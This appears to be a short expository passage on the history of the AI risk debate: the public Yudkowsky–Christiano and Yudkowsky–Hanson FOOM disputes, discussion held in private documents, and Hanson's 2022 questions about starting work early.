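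Much of the argument took place in public. Yudkowsky and Christiano published their dispute, including the passage where Yudkowsky calls some of Christiano's phrasing disingenuous. People have also publicly assessed who was right in the 2008 debate. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one participant thought a few of the questions could already be decided, and that on each of them one man was "clearly super wrong" and the other basically right.

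But much of the discussion happened in private. One reader of Adamczewski's summary guessed that it had already been discussed at length in private Google Docs, and said this made them reluctant to comment, since others had probably raised anything they could add. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments for AI risk tended to be less detailed than the old ones. Someone without access to the private documents may not be able to tell whether researchers argued the matter through or moved on without addressing it.

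Hanson conceded in 2022 that he had read only a small fraction of what others had written, and asked again why anyone who doubted foom would want to start work early. He had already heard four reasons in a 2019 thread, where he kept replying.
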